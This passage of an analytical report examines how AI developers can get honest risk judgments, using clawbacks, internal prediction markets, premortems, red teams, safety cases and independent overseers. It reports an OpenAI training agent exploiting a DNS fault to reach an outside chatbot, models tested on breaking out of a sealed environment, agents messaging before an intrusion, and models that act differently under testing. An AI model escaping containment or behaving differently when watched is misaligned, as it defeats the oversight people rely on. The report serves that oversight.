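The regulators reply that banks must stop paying out a person's deferred bonuses while investigating that person, and can use clawbacks afterwards. They also want banks to pay more in bonuses and less in salary, because a bank can cut a bonus after a bad decision but usually cannot cut a salary. This argument is reasonable for traders, whose decisions produce profits and losses that the bank can eventually measure. It is weaker for the people who check traders' decisions, because a bonus that the bank can cut can also influence their judgment.

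### Clawbacks for accounting errors

In 2022, the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a clawback rule that covers listed companies in every industry, but applies only when a company corrects significant errors in its accounts. Stock exchanges must require the company to recover any part of its executives' bonuses from the previous three years that they would not have earned on the correct figures, even if the executives did nothing wrong.

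The rule applies regardless of fault, so the company does not have to prove what an executive knew, and recovering pay is much easier than in the $100,000 example. But the rule covers only pay based on financial results or the share price, which excludes a bonus for releasing a model on schedule. It also does not apply when a decision turns out to be dangerous, as long as the company reported its accounts correctly. Anthropic's listing brings its executives under this rule, but the rule gives them no reason to judge catastrophic risk more carefully.

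Many companies adopted clawbacks voluntarily before the rule. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management*, found that after adoption, managers at these companies manipulated the accounts less but turned to other ways of raising short-term profits, such as cutting research spending. Profits and share prices rose at first, then fell back after about three years. These companies chose to adopt clawbacks, so they may have differed from others in ways the researchers could not measure.

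The same substitution could happen at an AI developer. If the company took back pay from staff who misreported test results, staff would report results more carefully but might also run fewer tests. Such a clawback would have given the hypothetical team one more reason to leave a danger off its list.

### What would separate safety staff from the company's value?

At a frontier developer, shares may matter more than any launch bonus. Suppose a risk assessor owns $5 million of the company's stock, and delaying a release would lower the price by 2 percent. The assessor would lose $100,000, the same amount as the bonus in the earlier example. The bankers' rule about business areas would not help much, because a company that mainly sells access to its models has few other businesses on which to base the assessor's pay.

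Anthropic's rules keep its trustees and required outside reviewers from having this stake. Doing the same for the employees who write risk assessments is harder, because technology companies rely heavily on shares to attract staff.

A developer could give its safety staff cash, or units in a broad investment fund, worth as much as the shares it would otherwise have offered. They would then have no direct financial reason to prefer a release. But they would miss out if the company did well, and some of the best candidates might choose a different team or employer. Safety staff would still want promotions, so the committee would have to ensure that managers who want a release don't decide who gets promoted.

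A different approach is to tie executives' pay to safety, as Microsoft has tried for cybersecurity. In 2024, a government review criticised the company over a Chinese hack of its email service. Its president, Brad Smith, then told Congress that one third of the individual-performance part of each senior leader's bonus would depend on cybersecurity. This gives leaders a reason to spend money on protection, but it covers the security of Microsoft's products and systems, not how well leaders judge catastrophic risk from AI.

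A bonus for a year without serious incidents would give executives a reason to call incidents minor, and a bonus for keeping models below a capability threshold would give them a reason to choose easy tests. The high-powered scheme for loan officers avoided this problem because the researchers already knew whether borrowers had repaid. A developer could copy it only for judgments that someone else can check fairly soon, for example by rewarding a safety team when outside testers find no serious faults that the team missed.

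## Can internal markets and anonymous forecasts reveal what staff believe?

A company can reward people for accurate judgments only if they say what they think. An engineer who expects a delay has good reasons to keep quiet in a launch meeting. In an internal prediction market, employees trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, such as a product launching on time. The engineer can profit by betting on a delay, and the company can let people trade anonymously. As more employees bet on a delay, the price of the on-time contract falls, and managers can read that price as the probability of an on-time launch.

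### How one trade moves the price

A company may have too few traders for every buyer to find a seller. The economist Robin Hanson designed a solution, which Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, sets out. A program always offers to trade, at prices that depend on what people have already bought. For a market with two outcomes, it uses this formula:

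***C* = *b* ln(e^(*q*₁/*b*) + e^(*q*₂/*b*))**

Here *q*₁ is the number of "on time" shares that traders hold, and *q*₂ is the number of "late" shares. Each winning share pays 1 unit, and the cost of a trade is the amount by which it raises *C*. The company chooses *b*, and with a larger *b*, each trade moves the price less. The price of a "late" share is e^(*q*₂/*b*) divided by the sum in the brackets.

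Suppose *b* is 100 and nobody has traded, so both outcomes are priced at 50 percent and *C* is 100 × ln 2, or about 69. An engineer thinks the launch has a 20 percent chance of being on time. To move the on-time price to that level, the engineer buys "late" shares until e^(*q*₂/100) equals 4, which takes 100 × ln 4, or about 139 shares. This raises *C* to 100 × ln 5, or about 161, so the shares cost about 92. They pay 139 if the launch is late, for a profit of 47, and nothing if it is on time, for a loss of 92.

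The trade earns 19 units on average by the engineer's estimate (0.8 × 139 − 92). Someone who thought a delay was only 60 percent likely would lose about 8 on average by pushing the price that far, so the price reflects how strong people's doubts are. The company pays for this information through its losses, which cannot exceed 69 units.

A manager who dislikes the new price could push it back to 50 percent for 47 units. If the units are dollars, that is little compared with a $100,000 launch bonus the manager might have at stake. But anyone who knows better can then profit by pushing the price down again, so the market needs enough informed people who don't share the manager's stake.

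### What happened at Google, Ford and Koch

Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied three of the largest company markets, at Google, Ford and an unnamed basic materials company. The draft version, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), *Corporate Prediction Markets*, names the third company as Koch Industries and gives these figures:

| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
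| Period | 2005–2007 | 2010 | 2008–2013 |
| Markets | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Main subjects | Company goals, such as launch dates and user numbers | Weekly car sales and the appeal of new features | Prices, economic data and politics |
| Market's mean squared error, compared with company experts' | About a quarter lower | About a quarter lower | 8 to 9 percent lower |

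The Ford comparison is the most demanding, because its experts forecast sales for a living and the company planned production around their forecasts. But it covers only six vehicle lines over 13 weeks, and the difference narrowly misses statistical significance. Google's result is statistically much stronger, but its experts were product managers. The organisers had asked them to divide the possible outcomes into equally likely ranges, and they may not have tried very hard to do so.

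Google's markets were also too optimistic. After allowing for other pricing errors, contracts on the best outcome for the company were overpriced by about 10 percentage points. Contracts on finishing projects on time were overpriced by about 24 points, while the markets on demand and product quality showed no significant optimism.

In Google's internal market, people working on a project, and their friends, were more likely than others to bet on its success. New employees were also optimistic, perhaps because they did not yet know that Google's deadlines were targets rather than forecasts. When the company's stock price rose 2 percent, contracts on good outcomes became 3 to 4 points more expensive, and the effect disappeared within days. This looks more like the effect of mood than an attempt to impress managers, since employees would have the same reason to impress managers every day.

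Project members and their friends made only about 10 percent of the trades. More experienced programmers at headquarters tended to bet against the optimists and make money. Over the two and a half years the bias essentially disappeared, as traders learned from each quarter's results and unsuccessful ones dropped out.

Koch's markets showed almost no bias from the start. Its traders were hand-picked, but they were also betting on things like oil prices, which they could not control and would not be blamed for. An AI developer's questions about its own models would be more like Google's questions about its own deadlines.

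Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, found that participation and success in Google's internal markets were skewed towards engineers and other quantitative employees. This skew does not harm accuracy, but managers should not treat the market price as a poll of all staff.

### Twelve forecasts at Hewlett-Packard

Markets can work with far fewer people. *Information Aggregation Mechanisms* (Chen and Plott, 2002) describes 12 forecasts at Hewlett-Packard between 1996 and 1999, nearly all about product sales. Between 7 and 26 people took part in each. They traded for a week, only at lunchtime and in the evening, because managers did not want the market to distract them from work.

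Hewlett-Packard had an official forecast for eight of the 12 markets, and the market came closer in six. In one, the company predicted sales of 249, the market predicted 230 and the result was 220. If the two methods were equally good, the market would still come closer in at least six out of eight about 14 percent of the time, so the score alone is not conclusive. But the market correctly showed whether the official forecast was too high or too low all eight times.

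Some of the improvements were tiny. For another product, the official forecast was 1,838 and the market's was 1,794, but actual sales were 1,152. As Chen and Plott point out, a market can only collect information that somebody already has. The OpenAI team that noticed its agents exchanging messages before the Hugging Face intrusion did not understand what it was seeing, so a market might not have helped.

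The company also used the official forecast to set sales quotas and pay, so people had reasons to skew it, as they do with a risk assessment that determines whether a product ships. A later test at Intel used a system similar to pooled betting on horse races. The system beat the official sales forecast 59 percent of the time, according to *A Parimutuel-like Mechanism from Information Aggregation*.

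### Why most companies stopped

Another economist praised the results from markets at Google, Ford and Koch, and Hanson replied that the companies had discontinued them, according to Information Transfer Economics (2015). *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021) reports that Google's market ended after its main advocates left, and that Hewlett-Packard's seems to have ended when its academic collaboration did.

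Yagudin and colleagues are much more certain that companies abandon internal markets than they are about why. Likely reasons include clumsy software and the difficulty of writing questions that are precise enough to bet on and still useful for a decision. Managers may not notice if a market makes decisions 20 percent better. Yagudin and colleagues also argue that a really valuable method would have spread, because employees who had seen it work would take it to their next employer.

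That argument assumes managers want the information. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior management shut down or limited a market after it forecast trouble with a project. One of those projects became a famous debacle. These are anecdotes, and nobody has counted the markets that raised false alarms. But a chief executive may well prefer not to have a public measure of a favourite project's chances. Overcoming Bias' *Fail Faster* argues that when few firms use internal markets, even proposing one for a project suggests that people are not telling the truth about it.

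Google's managers reacted better at least once. After the company had failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive, one leader told staff that the market had predicted this, and joked about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing". Managers changed the plan and made the hire the next quarter. An AI developer that wants such warnings would benefit from having its board own the market, so that the people running a launch could not close it.

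### Why a catastrophe is hard to bet on

A contract on human extinction cannot pay the winner, so nobody would buy it at any price, however worried they were. Lesser disasters distort the price too. Suppose a trader thinks a disaster has a 10 percent chance of happening, and that money would be worth a tenth as much afterwards. The most this trader should pay for a contract worth $1 is:

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1 cents

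Managers who read that price as a probability would think the risk was about 1 percent.

Market prices are also poor at distinguishing small probabilities, because traders earn so little by correcting them. With *b* at 100, a trader who knows that a risk is 1 in 1,000 when the market price implies 1 in 100 can expect to earn about 0.7 units by correcting it, compared with 19 for the engineer who expected a late launch. Outside a company, a trader correcting the same mistake would have to tie up 99 cents to gain one, possibly for years. At Google and Koch, events priced below 20 percent happened slightly more often than their prices implied, but that evidence is too coarse to show how accurately either market would price a 1 in 1,000 risk.

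Prices can also influence the decisions they are meant to inform. If a market puts the chance of a serious incident after release at 30 percent, the company may delay the release and fix the model. Traders who expect this will push the price down. A manager who reads the lower price as a sign that the model is already safe may then decide not to delay.

Traders may be able to cause what they bet on. An engineer who bet that a project would be late could work slowly, and one who bet on a security breach this year could leave a vulnerability unpatched. Small prizes make this unlikely inside a company. The stakes are higher on public markets. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates them, has warned exchanges about bets on whether a person will say certain words or attend an event, according to Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*.

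### Can better questions get around this?

One solution is to have staff bet on related events that resolve quickly, such as outside testers breaking a new model's protections. Bettors will still be alive to collect their winnings, and the probabilities are large enough for a market to estimate. In the hypothetical release, staff could have bet on whether the model would cross the threshold once someone reran the three crashed tests, and the company would have had to rerun those tests to settle the bets.

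Optimism in Google's markets was worst on whether staff would finish their own projects, which suggests choosing events that outsiders control. Such a market still measures catastrophic risk only indirectly.

Staff could also bet on what a panel will later conclude. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic's staff could have bet on whether METR would find it plausible that the company's models had crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research, and they would have had an answer by November. But METR's opinion is only as good as its access and independence. If the panel were the company's own executives, staff would be betting on what management wanted to hear. Ford went even further in some later markets and paid traders according to the final market price. Cowgill and Zitzewitz call these "beauty contests" because a trader wins by guessing what other traders will think, whether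 or not it is true.

Robin Hanson has long promoted conditional markets, and GiveWell's *A conversation with Robin Hanson on January 15, 2014* (2014) records the benefits he sees in them and the obstacles. In a typical design, staff would bet on whether a serious incident will follow if the company releases the model, and everyone would get their money back if the company doesn't release it. Because of the refund, traders who expect the company to heed a warning and cancel the release can't profit from that by betting against an incident.

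The price can still mislead managers. Suppose one more test will show, with equal probability, that the risk of an incident is either 2 percent or 20 percent, and the company will release the model only if it is 2. Traders know that any release will follow a good result, so they price the conditional contract at 2 percent. A manager who sees that price and releases the model without running the test is taking an 11 percent risk, the average of the two. The company could avoid this by opening the market after all the evidence is in, or by making a few of its decisions at random, though no company should release a possibly catastrophic model at random. Ford didn't have this problem with its markets on car features because it showed every feature to a focus group regardless of the price.

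### Surveys and scored forecasts

An anonymous survey is cheaper than a market and can cover any danger, including those that would leave nobody alive to settle the bets. Anonymity somewhat reduces the fear of speaking up, though not by much in a six-person risk team, where colleagues can guess who wrote what. But a survey doesn't reward careful thought, and it gives careless and careful answers equal weight.

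Scored forecasts are a compromise in which each person privately gives a probability and somebody later scores it against the result, for example with the Brier score from the forecasting tournament. Under this rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes a bad finding has a 30 percent chance but reports 10 percent to please the boss can expect to score 0.08 worse on average. An outside party could hold the names and give the board only the probabilities and track records.

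Small groups may forecast better by combining individual predictions than by trading. In experiments at Hewlett-Packard's laboratories, Chen, Fine and Huberman (2001), in *Forecasting Uncertain Events with Small Groups*, measured people's attitudes to risk, then used them to combine individual predictions. The combined forecast far outperformed both the market and the best individual. For a safety team, scored forecasts also let the board see each person's reasoning and error, which it can't see from a single market price.

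Internal markets and anonymous forecasts do not solve the problem of rare events. Reporting a 1 percent risk as 0.1 percent worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.00016, about 500 times less than in the previous example. Anonymity only reveals doubts that people are hiding, so it does not correct a bias that the whole staff shares.

For a company starting from nothing, scored forecasts seem the best first step. They need fewer participants than internal markets and no trading software, and the company can compare the results with the record of similar events, as in reference-class forecasting. Yagudin and colleagues also generally prefer alternatives to internal markets. However, *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*, by a veteran of a large forecasting project, reports that most firms that tried either method have given it up.

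### What AI developers disclose, and what they forbid

There is little public evidence that frontier developers use internal markets or anonymous forecasts to judge danger. Yagudin and colleagues noted that Google had started a new internal market by the end of 2021, but this was before today's models and isn't evidence that Google uses the market to assess catastrophic risk. Anthropic's survey of 16 people came closer, but its answer options were too broad for a forecast.

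Developers have been more active in stopping staff from betting on outside markets. In December 2025, a few accounts on Polymarket, a public prediction market, bet that OpenAI would release a new model by December 13. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 in total, The Information reported. The timing looks suspicious but does not prove that the traders worked at OpenAI. According to Semafor, OpenAI updated its policy to ban employees from betting on confidential information and fired someone who broke the rule. Semafor asked more than 100 companies and other organisations about their policies and found that few had explicit rules.

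In May 2026, US prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with crimes including commodities fraud and money laundering, alleging that the engineer made more than $1.2 million on Polymarket by using confidential company information about search trends (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). It was the first such case against an employee of a listed company, according to Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026).

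Regulators are tightening the rules for public markets as well:

- Some exchanges bar insiders from particular contracts. Bloomberg Government's *Prediction Market Bets Amplify Rumor-Fueled Risks for Companies* gives the example of a bet on Tesla's quarterly production.
- In June 2026 the CFTC proposed new tests for whether a contract is in the public interest. It would weigh the risks of manipulation, leaks and misuse by insiders, according to Akin Gump's *CFTC Proposes New Framework for Regulating Prediction Markets*.
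- The CFTC also proposed making exchanges collect customers' employers and occupations, DeFi Rate's *CFTC Proposes Employer, Occupation Reporting Requirement for Prediction Market Traders* reports. On November 23 it adopted permanent reporting rules that require trader identification (Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Made Prediction Markets Permanent. Now Every Trader Gets a File*).

The June proposal could also affect public contracts on AI disasters. According to The Block's *CFTC unveils sweeping rule proposal for fast-growing prediction markets*, a bet on whether Islamic State will kill more than ten civilians in an attack would count as involving terrorism under the proposal. A contract on a terrorist attack planned with an AI model's help would presumably be treated the same way.

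AI developers have good reason to stop employees from using company secrets to bet on Polymarket, but doing so deprives the public of a possible source of honest opinion about AI risk. An internal market keeps those secrets within the company and is meant to draw on what insiders know.

Listed companies face a further difficulty because the price in an internal market can be inside information. If a market showed Anthropic's staff a 70 percent chance that the next model would fail its safety tests, they would know something that shareholders did not. Hanson (2007), in *Insider Trading and Prediction Markets*, warned that insider-trading rules might discourage companies from trying such markets at all. Google handled this by not running markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue. A frontier developer can't do the same with safety, because it would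 have to leave out the questions it most needs answered. It could instead restrict the market to a few dozen people whom it already bars from trading its shares at sensitive times. Koch's market had 57 traders, which was enough at least for forecasting oil prices.

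## Do premortems, red teams and assigned critics change decisions?

Anonymous forecasts help only if somebody already has doubts. When a whole team is confident, a company can make people look for reasons to doubt. It can hold a premortem, in which the team assumes its plan has failed and explains why. It can also assign one member to argue against the plan, or set up a red team, a group whose job is to attack a system, plan or argument. The same managers still make the decision, so these methods can change it only by changing those managers' minds.

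### The steps of a premortem

The psychologist Gary Klein invented the method. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes a typical session:

1. The team hears the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone separately writes down every reason they can think of, especially those they would normally keep quiet about.
4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and they keep going until they have recorded them all.
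5. The project manager later goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

In a premortem, everyone is asked to find problems, so raising one is less likely to seem disloyal than in an ordinary meeting. Participants also write their answers separately, which keeps the first speaker from steering everyone else.

In one of Klein's examples, a team was building software for planning military air campaigns. A team member who had said nothing in a long opening meeting later pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

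The hypothetical risk team dropped the risk that its model behaves differently during tests, because nobody could measure it. A premortem doesn't require measurement, so one of the six members might well have written that the model knew it was being tested. But the list would then have gone to a manager who had a launch in three weeks and could have ignored it.

### What improved by 30 percent?

In a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, people who imagined that an event had already happened gave about 30 percent more reasons for it, as Collins explains in *The premortem*. The researchers did not test whether those reasons were correct. But Klein cited the study when he wrote that imagining this "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%", and many people have since repeated the figure as a gain in accuracy.

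Extra reasons can still make the exercise worthwhile, for example if a team lists 13 ways to fail instead of 10 and one of the new ones is a real danger. The study doesn't show how often that happens.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested how premortems affect confidence by having 178 students evaluate a plan using one of five methods. According to Collins, confidence fell about twice as much after a premortem as after listing pros and cons, or cons alone. This is a fair test of whether premortems reduce confidence, but lower confidence is not always more accurate. If plans like this one succeed 70 percent of the time, a team whose confidence drops from 90 percent to 50 is still off by 20 percentage points.

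In four newer experiments, Gandhi (2021) found that premortems reduced overconfidence but also made people more likely to blame outside causes. The experiments had 85 to 937 participants and covered basketball predictions, fantasy football, health goals and word puzzles. Klein quotes two reasons of this kind from a large company's premortem: interest faded when the chief executive retired, and a government agency changed its policies. An AI team could similarly list skilled hackers and reckless rivals without mentioning that its own tests were too short. The leader could prevent this by asking for at least two reasons that would be the team's own fault.

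### Assigned critics and sincere ones

A devil's advocate is someone a group assigns to argue against its plan, whatever that person thinks. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared such critics with sincere dissenters in experiments published in 2001. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with an assigned critic, even when those groups knew that the assigned critic believed the objection. In a related experiment, hearing an assigned critic led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

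Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of earlier experiments is more favourable to devil's advocates. It found that people made better decisions when a devil's advocate criticised an expert's recommendation than when they received the recommendation alone. The two findings are compatible because Schwenk compared an assigned critic with no critic, while Nemeth compared an assigned critic with someone who actually disagreed. Both relied on laboratory tasks in which nobody's shares or career depended on the answer.

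An assigned critic's objections can leave a group surer of itself. When a competent colleague who has seen the same evidence sincerely disagrees, the group has reason to wonder why. It has no such reason with an assigned critic, because everyone knows why the critic is objecting. The group only has to think of a reply, and thinking of replies is the "defensive bolstering" that Tetlock and colleagues saw in people who had already taken a position. Afterwards the critic drops the role, and the group can say that it has tested the plan.

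So a company would do better to find people who already disagree and give them time, data and a hearing. Most risk teams probably include such a person. In the hypothetical team, two members wanted a stricter threshold before the pilot run, and either would have made a better critic than a volunteer. Managers can still overrule sincere critics, as Thiokol's did when their engineers warned about the O-rings.

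### Attacking the model or attacking the argument

At AI developers, "red teaming" usually means attacking a model or the systems around it to find dangerous behaviour. OpenAI has groups of its strongest models try to break out of the sealed environment where it trains them, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese summary of the company's November document on managing risk. Before OpenAI releases a frontier model, an automated system attacks the model's protections, and outsiders test the most capable models.

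A successful attack is hard to dismiss, because once a model has reached the internet, nobody can argue that it can't. A failed attack is much easier to misread. Suppose a flaw exists and each day of attacks has an independent 5 percent chance of finding it. After 20 days, there is still a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) that the attackers have missed it, and a manager who wants to launch will take the lack of findings as good news.

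The other kind of red team attacks the argument that a model is safe. It would ask the hypothetical team why the model got only two hours per task, who chose the threshold and when, and which dangers were left off the list. This targets the bias more directly, but it produces objections rather than break-ins, and managers can always disagree with an objection.

Anthropic is the clearest public example of a developer that uses internal critics, since its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer read staff criticism of each draft risk report before they decide. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can also question an argument, but it advises on whether to go ahead as well, so its members are more like judges than critics. 日本時事新聞 reports that the group "may" check the decisions at each stage, which suggests that it does not check all of them.

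Criticism of this kind has changed documents. For example, Anthropic rewrote parts of its first sabotage report after METR asked questions about it. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published an example in which a critique of the argument, rather than a test of the model, stopped or delayed a release. OpenAI's board committee has asked for delays, but nobody outside the company knows why. The critics may have been right that there was no reason to stop a release, or they may have had little influence.

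### The aircraft that was "safe anyway"

A safety case sets out the whole argument in one place, where a red team can attack it. It can also encourage its writers to collect only the evidence that supports their argument. The best-documented example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft that Britain's Royal Air Force began flying in 1969.

On September 2, 2006, the RAF aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Fuel had reached a pipe that ran at about 400 degrees, probably after overflowing during mid-air refuelling. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, which a training company reposted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the danger to design changes in about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

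The Nimrod had a safety case, which Britain had required for military aircraft since 2002. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the first two parts and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team wrote the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to the passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

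Haddon-Cave found "a widespread assumption" among those involved that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case therefore became paperwork, and each organisation let the problem through:

- BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified", and deliberately did not tell its customer how many. The fire hazard from the hot pipe was in both groups.
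- The ministry's team put a fairly junior person in charge and did not read BAE's reports carefully. It later rated the fire hazard "Tolerable".
- QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of the reports.

In November 2004, while the work was still going on, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". People who were looking for ways the aircraft could catch fire would probably have treated it as one.

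Motivated reasoning does not explain all of this. BAE's silence about the open hazards was deliberate, and the ministry was trying to cut its support costs by 20 percent. But the assumption that the aircraft was safe helps to explain why so few people minded what was missing, since anyone who held it would see an open hazard as unfinished paperwork.

Other safety cases had similar faults. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) called many military safety cases "self-fulfilling" because they were written to argue that equipment was safe instead of to find out how it might not be. He also recommended the safety engineer Tim Kelly's list of traps to avoid. One is the "apologetic" safety case, an explanation of why it is fine that something doesn't quite work. A safety case that excused the hypothetical team's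 three crashed tests would be an example. Another trap is a shortage of people with the skills to challenge an argument rather than build it.

### Should anyone still write safety cases?

Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that writers would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. He said they should be short and easy to understand, with most of the effort going into the worst hazards. Very few people at the Nimrod's base had known that its safety case existed, and he wanted the people who flew and maintained the aircraft to help write the new risk cases.

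Haddon-Cave also wanted the regulator or the armed services, not industry, to write risk cases, and the regulator to own them. This is a different kind of independence from hiring an outside adviser. QinetiQ was a separate organisation, but that made no difference because its staff had not read the reports. The ministry accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, including a new independent airworthiness authority, according to Haddon-Cave's 2009 statement, *Nimrod Review*. British military aircraft still need safety cases, and the official manual, MAA's *MASSC*, has a chapter on their pitfalls.

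The Nimrod case also supports the use of safety cases more than its reputation suggests. The dangerous pipe had been there for more than 30 years before anyone had to write a safety case. The exercise then listed the fire hazard as H73. The people involved failed to assess it properly, but without the exercise it might never have been listed. The review also covers an aircraft that crashed, and nobody has counted the safety cases that led engineers to fix a fault in time.

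Supporters of safety cases for AI propose a similar use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) draws on older industries and describes safety cases as frameworks for thinking about a system's safety from development until after deployment. On that view, a safety case has failed if nobody revises it, even if every statement in it was true when someone signed it.

### Lessons for OpenAI's safety cases

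OpenAI began to adopt safety cases in autumn 2026, and its own staff write them. If the engineers who run training and respond to alerts take part, this avoids a problem with the Nimrod safety case, whose authors had little contact with the people operating the aircraft. But no regulator is responsible for OpenAI's safety cases, and the staff who write them work for a company that wants the training run to continue.

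A simple precaution would be to put the number of open hazards on the first page, with the name of whoever decided that each could wait. The customer would then have noticed that 40 percent of the hazards in BAE's document were still open. In the hypothetical release, the chief executive would have seen three crashed tests next to the words "below threshold".

The document also has to change when events contradict it. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training exploited a fault in DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work ran for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. In August, the company had announced a 30-minute limit for showing an alert was false, so either the limit did not yet cover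 this alert or staff did not meet it.

OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent barriers. Its monitoring now stops a job automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet. A safety case that relied on the old isolation, or on people stopping a job quickly, would have needed rewriting that week. OpenAI seems to have recognized this, since its September guidelines include a section on investigating misalignment incidents.

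A reviewer may sign off on a document without reading it. OpenAI could check for this by planting errors in a draft, which software testers call error seeding. A reviewer who had not opened the draft would find none of them. Seeding can also be used to estimate how many real errors reviewers miss. Suppose someone outside the project plants ten errors, and the reviewers find six of them along with nine real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, there are about 15 real errors, and the reviewers have missed about six. Real errors are probably harder to find, so the true number would be higher.

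## How do AI developers' safeguards compare with standards in other industries?

How much a careful reviewer of a safety case can achieve depends on who appointed them, what evidence they get and whether their objections can block a decision. The table compares four established risk reviewers with their counterparts at Anthropic and OpenAI. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve risk reports, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust check them. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group advises management, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees both.

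| | Trial's data monitoring committee | Auditor of a listed US company | Director of Naval Reactors | Bank's chief risk officer | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the judge | Usually the sponsor | A committee of independent directors | Two government departments, with the president's approval | The bank | Company appoints the officer; Trust approves outside reviewers | Leadership appoints the group; committee comes from the nonprofit's board |
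| Who pays | Sponsor | Company | Government | Bank | Company pays the officer | Company pays the group |
| Stake in the outcome | By custom, no shares in the sponsor | No shares | None in sales or profits | Often paid partly in shares | Chief executive has one; trustees have none | Staff may own shares; directors may consider only the mission on safety |
| Evidence | Results by treatment, usually before the sponsor | The company's books | Technical proposals, with written dissents | The bank's risk data | Full report and staff objections; board and Trust usually get them after the decision | Test and safeguard reports; committee can ask for more |
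| Stop or advise | Advises | Can refuse to endorse the accounts | Can stop work | Varies; management can often overrule | Chief executive and officer can stop a release; board and Trust have a veto in one case | Group advises; committee can stop a release |
| Protection from removal | Little | Managers cannot dismiss the auditor; directors can | Eight-year term, which both departments must agree to cut short | Varies | Board can change the Trust's powers over risk reports | Group members serve one-year terms |
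| Duty to publish | None during the trial | Yearly opinion on the accounts | Little | None | Risk report every three to six months, under its own policy | Test results for major releases, under its own policy |

### The largest gaps

Overseers at AI developers have less protection from removal than their counterparts in some other industries. Two departments must agree before a director of Naval Reactors who holds up a submarine can lose the job. OpenAI's leadership can replace a difficult adviser within a year, and Anthropic's board can take away the Trust's veto without the Trust's consent. Pay is a smaller difference, since drug companies pay the committees that monitor their trials and listed companies pay their auditors.

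A trial's committee usually sees the results broken down by treatment before the sponsor does, whereas Anthropic's board and Trust normally read the risk report after management has acted on it.

The biggest gap, which the table doesn't show, is that American AI developers normally decide for themselves when to release a model. A drug company has to convince the FDA before it can sell a drug, which provides another check if the trial's committee misses a danger. The US government has intervened after an AI release, though. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) records that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release in June, citing national security. That order relied on export controls, which are a poor substitute for a safety review before release.

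AI developers do better in some respects. Anthropic tells the public far more about its risk judgments than a bank's risk officer or a clinical trial's committee does. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, while many chief risk officers receive shares in the bank they are supposed to restrain. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, whereas a clinical trial's committee can only recommend stopping the trial. Most of these strengths have yet to be shown in practice, and the companies could remove several of them by changing their own policies.

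### What twelve companies put in writing

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues from the nonprofit SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. On each criterion, a company scored 0 percent if its framework did not mention the practice and 100 percent if it described the practice to the highest standard. Phrases such as "may consider" earned less than firm commitments. Two researchers did the first round of scoring, and two others checked the results for consistency.

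Anthropic came first overall with 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33, and the median was 18. Three of the criteria bear directly on independence:

| | Board risk committee | Independent challenge to management | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% or less | 10% or less | 10% |
| Meta | 10% or less | 25% | 0% |
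| Microsoft | 10% or less | 10% or less | 50% |
| xAI | 10% or less | 10% or less | 10% |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | 10% or less | 50% | 25% |

All 12 companies scored zero on whether they promise not to interfere with what outside evaluators report. Anthropic has since given up its veto over the risk analysis that METR's embedded team produces.

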